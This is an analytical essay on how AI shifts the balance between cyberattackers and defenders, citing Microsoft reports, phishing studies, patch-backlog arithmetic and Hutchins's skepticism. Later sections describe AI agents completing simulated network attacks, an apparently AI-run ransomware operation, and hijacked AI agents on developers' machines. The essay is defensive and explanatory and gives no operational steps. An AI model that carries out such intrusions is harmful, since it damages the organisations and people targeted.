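The best-known figures on AI phishing appeared in Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025), which gave click rates of 54 percent for AI-automated emails and 12 percent for standard ones. They match the results of an experiment by Heiding, Lermen, Kao, Schneier and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the email they received.

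| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing message | 12% |
| Personalized by human experts | 54% |
| Personalized by AI alone | 54% |
| Personalized by AI with human help | 56% |

The main difference was between generic and personalized messages. AI did about as well as the experts, but the groups were too small to show that the two are equal. With 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 73 percent.

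AI mainly reduces the work needed for personalized phishing. If an expert needs half an hour to research a person and write the message, they can send 16 messages in an eight-hour day and get about nine clicks. Software that writes a thousand messages of the same quality would get about 540 clicks. Not every click leads to a break-in, and the phishing-resistant sign-in Lambert recommends would stop many of these victims from giving away a usable credential.

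Figures from real incidents are harder to interpret. According to *Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine article on that year's *Digital Defense Report*, phishing rose from 7 to 23 percent of the incidents in which Microsoft identified how attackers got in. Coker thinks generative AI is probably part of the reason. But social engineering, the general term for tricking people, fell from 15 to 7 percent. Phishing is a kind of social engineering, so Microsoft must have counted it separately. Up to half of the increase in phishing could therefore come from a change in how the company sorted its cases.

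North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false names use AI more thoroughly. Microsoft's March report describes a group Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, which used AI to invent names, match résumés to job advertisements and put workers' faces on stolen identity documents. Some workers used voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they used AI to answer colleagues and do the work. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published in October, found that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, though some had gone much further than others.

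Such a worker doesn't need a stolen password, because the employer issues a real account. Lambert's approach only partly helps. Limiting each employee's permissions reduces the damage an impostor can do, but anomaly detection has little to flag if the impostor has behaved the same way since the first day.

### Reconnaissance and new exploits

Attackers also use AI to study their targets, researching people, technologies and published flaws before a break-in. Once they are inside, according to Microsoft's March report, AI explains the unfamiliar network, identifies the valuable machines and suggests which accounts and connections lead to them. In Lambert's terms, AI helps the intruder draw the attack graph. In the cases Microsoft had seen by March, attackers mostly used AI for advice on lateral movement and carried it out themselves.

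The change in exploits is larger. In a November digest of its 2026 report, Microsoft (2026) puts the median time between a flaw's discovery "in the wild" and a working attack at less than 24 hours. Murphy and Stone estimated about three weeks for the years before AI. The figures may not measure the same interval, and Microsoft's does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Coker reports that attacks through public-facing applications rose from 15 to 24 percent of incidents, a rise he also links to AI.

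Only a small share of published flaws turn up in known attacks. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), a summary on the company's website, counts nearly 40,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, most of them within a week of disclosure. The periods differ slightly, but that is about three for every thousand published. Threat intelligence is supposed to help defenders identify those few and fix them first, though defenders often have only days to do so.

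### Speed after entry

Coker reports that AI had cut the time attackers need to find credentials, move through a victim's network and remove data from days to minutes. This affects Lambert's argument more than better phishing does, because he relies on defenders to notice intruders while they are still moving through the network. In the example of Dana's stolen cookie, an analyst needed 20 minutes to investigate one sign-in, so an intruder who finished in 15 would be gone before the analyst was done.

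In tests, the strongest models completed long simulated attacks without human help. According to Microsoft's digest, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Openly available models were about seven months behind at directing attacks, so any safeguards on the leading models may give defenders only that much extra time.

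Microsoft's test network had no defenders, so it left out the part of the contest that Lambert cares about. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5 percent chance of raising an alert, an attacker would have about a 19 percent chance (0.95³²) of completing them all unnoticed. With a 1 percent chance per step, that would rise to 72 percent. The attacker's chance depends heavily on how well the defender monitors the network, and an alert is useful only if someone or something acts on it before the last step.

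Attackers were also using AI agents outside the laboratory by July 2026, when the security company Sysdig documented a ransomware attack it named JADEPUFFER. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) calls it one of the first documented cases in which a language model carried out a ransomware operation from start to finish. The researchers also found signs of a person directing the agent. They say on the podcast that AI agents can make attacks faster and more adaptable.

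Microsoft later saw other AI-run intrusions that resembled JADEPUFFER. In every case, the attacker got in through an internet-facing service running software with a known flaw. Installing the available fix or taking the service off the internet would have prevented entry by that route. AI-run intrusions were still rare, and people still directed most complex intrusions in meaningful ways.

### Finding and fixing flaws

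Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla, for example, has used Mythos to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes MDASH, a system in which several AI models search software for flaws. It also discusses a group of flaws from the company's monthly fixes of May 12, 2026, including one that an attacker could exploit remotely without signing in. The record number of published flaws is partly good news because researchers found and reported many of them.

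Still, finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker writes a fix and customers install it. WinFuture's *Microsoft warnt* (2026), a German article on the 2026 report, attributes the delay to a lack of automated testing and slow development processes. Attackers can also locate the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix, and AI makes this quicker. Customers who install the fix late may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

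Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it falls. This could happen even if defenders keep improving. Suppose a company used to find 100 flaws a month and fix them all. If AI doubles the number it finds to 200, while the number it can fix rises by only 10 each month, its backlog will grow until it can fix 200 a month.

| Month | Found | Fixed | Still open at month's end |
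|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 450 |
| 15 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| 19 | 200 | 290 | 0 |

After n months, the backlog is 95n − 5n² flaws. It peaks at 450 and takes 19 months to clear, even though the company fixes more flaws every month. If the company could never fix more than 200 a month, the backlog would stay at 450.

This is the best argument for expecting attackers to gain first and defenders later. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but the defender gets the full benefit only after the backlog is gone. Miessler forecast the same order because he thought defenders' AI would need time to learn about their organizations. The calculation also shows that the defenders' later gain depends on companies learning to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

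### Help for security analysts

Lambert's 2023 argument concerned using AI to make sense of large amounts of data, and the amount has kept growing. In its October report, Microsoft (2026) reports more than 165 trillion signals a day, up from 65 trillion in 2023. It says security leaders no longer lack information but struggle with the complexity of what they have to protect.

Microsoft ran an early randomized trial of its AI assistant, Security Copilot, in which outside participants summarized an incident, analyzed a script, wrote a report and chose a response. TechRadar's *Microsoft report claims US opponents are gearing up for an AI war* reports that people with the assistant were 44 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster, and that 86 percent said it made them more productive. Experienced analysts gained less. In figures Microsoft published in March 2024, they were 7 percent more accurate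 and 22 percent faster, although TechRadar describes the gains as independent of expertise. That pattern fits Lambert's prediction that generative AI would "upskill" defenders, because people with less skill have more to gain.

The models in those trials are now several generations old, and the set exercises were easier than daily security work. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used records from real security teams and found that teams took about 30 percent less time to resolve an incident after adopting Microsoft's assistant. They could not rule out other causes, since early adopters may have been improving anyway.

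Gains of this size are too small to offset the shortening of attacks from days to minutes. Suppose an assistant cuts an investigation from 60 minutes to 44. That changes the outcome only when the intruder needs between 44 and 60 minutes to reach the main server. The analyst would have stopped an intruder who needs two days even without the assistant, and still can't stop one who needs 30 minutes.

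Automatic response could make a bigger difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*, an article on the 2025 report, relays a claim by Microsoft, which sells the products, that AI had cut its response times from hours to seconds. That would be fast enough to stop the intruder who needs 30 minutes, provided the software recognizes the attack.

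Defenders' use of AI also gives attackers new targets. Microsoft's digest reports that 88 percent of enterprises are experimenting with AI agents. Each agent adds a point to the attack graph because it needs permissions to do its job, and an attacker who takes it over gains those permissions. In one case, malware hijacked AI tools on developers' machines and leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. Malicious browser extensions posing as AI assistants were installed nearly 900,000 times and collected users' chat histories. Asking a person to approve an agent's actions is only a partial safeguard, because Microsoft's testers saw people ignore the prompts.

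### Hutchins on machine speed

Marcus Hutchins, also known as MalwareTech, doubts that the speed of AI attacks is new. In a September 2026 article, he recalls the Morris worm, which infected a tenth of the internet in less than 24 hours in 1988, and SQL Slammer, which doubled its victims every 8.5 seconds in 2003, a rate that turns one infected machine into more than a thousand in a minute and a half. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting.

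He also argues that most criminals have little reason to adopt AI, since they can buy a ready-made service that works better than what a model would build for them. He thinks the public overestimates AI attacks because security companies compete to publicize every case. One widely reported example, "the first AI-powered ransomware", turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

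Hutchins is right that defenders have faced very fast attacks before, but a worm is fast because it repeats the same few steps. Once defenders fix the flaw it uses on a machine, it cannot get in. An AI agent that finds one route closed can look for another, which used to require a skilled person working at human speed. This combination of speed and adaptability is newer, and JADEPUFFER is an early example.

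Even so, most of the evidence supports his advice on defense. The ten main takeaways of the 2026 report still list phishing-resistant sign-in and strict limits on administrators' access among the best safeguards (Microsoft, 2026). Coker quotes the company on its own test attacks against identity systems: "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI". The usual failure is that too many accounts have too much access all the time. Defenders who remove a route stop an adaptable agent from using it, even though such an agent can try more routes than a worm.

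Microsoft sells AI security products, and it used both the 2024 study of state hackers and the 2026 report to promote AI as a defense. Alarming reports about attackers and hopeful ones about defensive AI both help sales. Its statements that AI-run attacks remain rare and that older safeguards still work best are more convincing because they go against this commercial interest, although Microsoft also sells sign-in and access controls.

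### Microsoft's view of who is ahead

Coker's article claims that attackers have gained the advantage, but the report's introductory pages don't say which side is ahead. The opening statement, by Microsoft's Terrell Cox and Mike Yeh, describes AI as speeding up both attack and defense. The takeaways make the same point and add that the abilities that help attackers "can strengthen defense".

Coker and WinFuture both read the full report as going further. Coker writes that attackers are getting the benefits of AI first and that defenders have to close the gap. According to WinFuture, Microsoft's position is that attackers have an advantage now and that defenders could see similar benefits in the long run. These are the journalists' paraphrases, but the two outlets published similar readings within hours of each other, and those readings fit Microsoft's forecast of a growing backlog of unpatched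 flaws.

Lambert's position is compatible with that reading, since he wrote as if defenders still had to regain the advantage. But he and Microsoft differ in what they expect AI to change. His December 2025 essay is about how defenders can change the "physics" of cyber defense. Microsoft's report used the same word ten months later for AI's effect on cybersecurity as a whole, and the first effects it listed were faster attacks and cheaper access to sophisticated methods.
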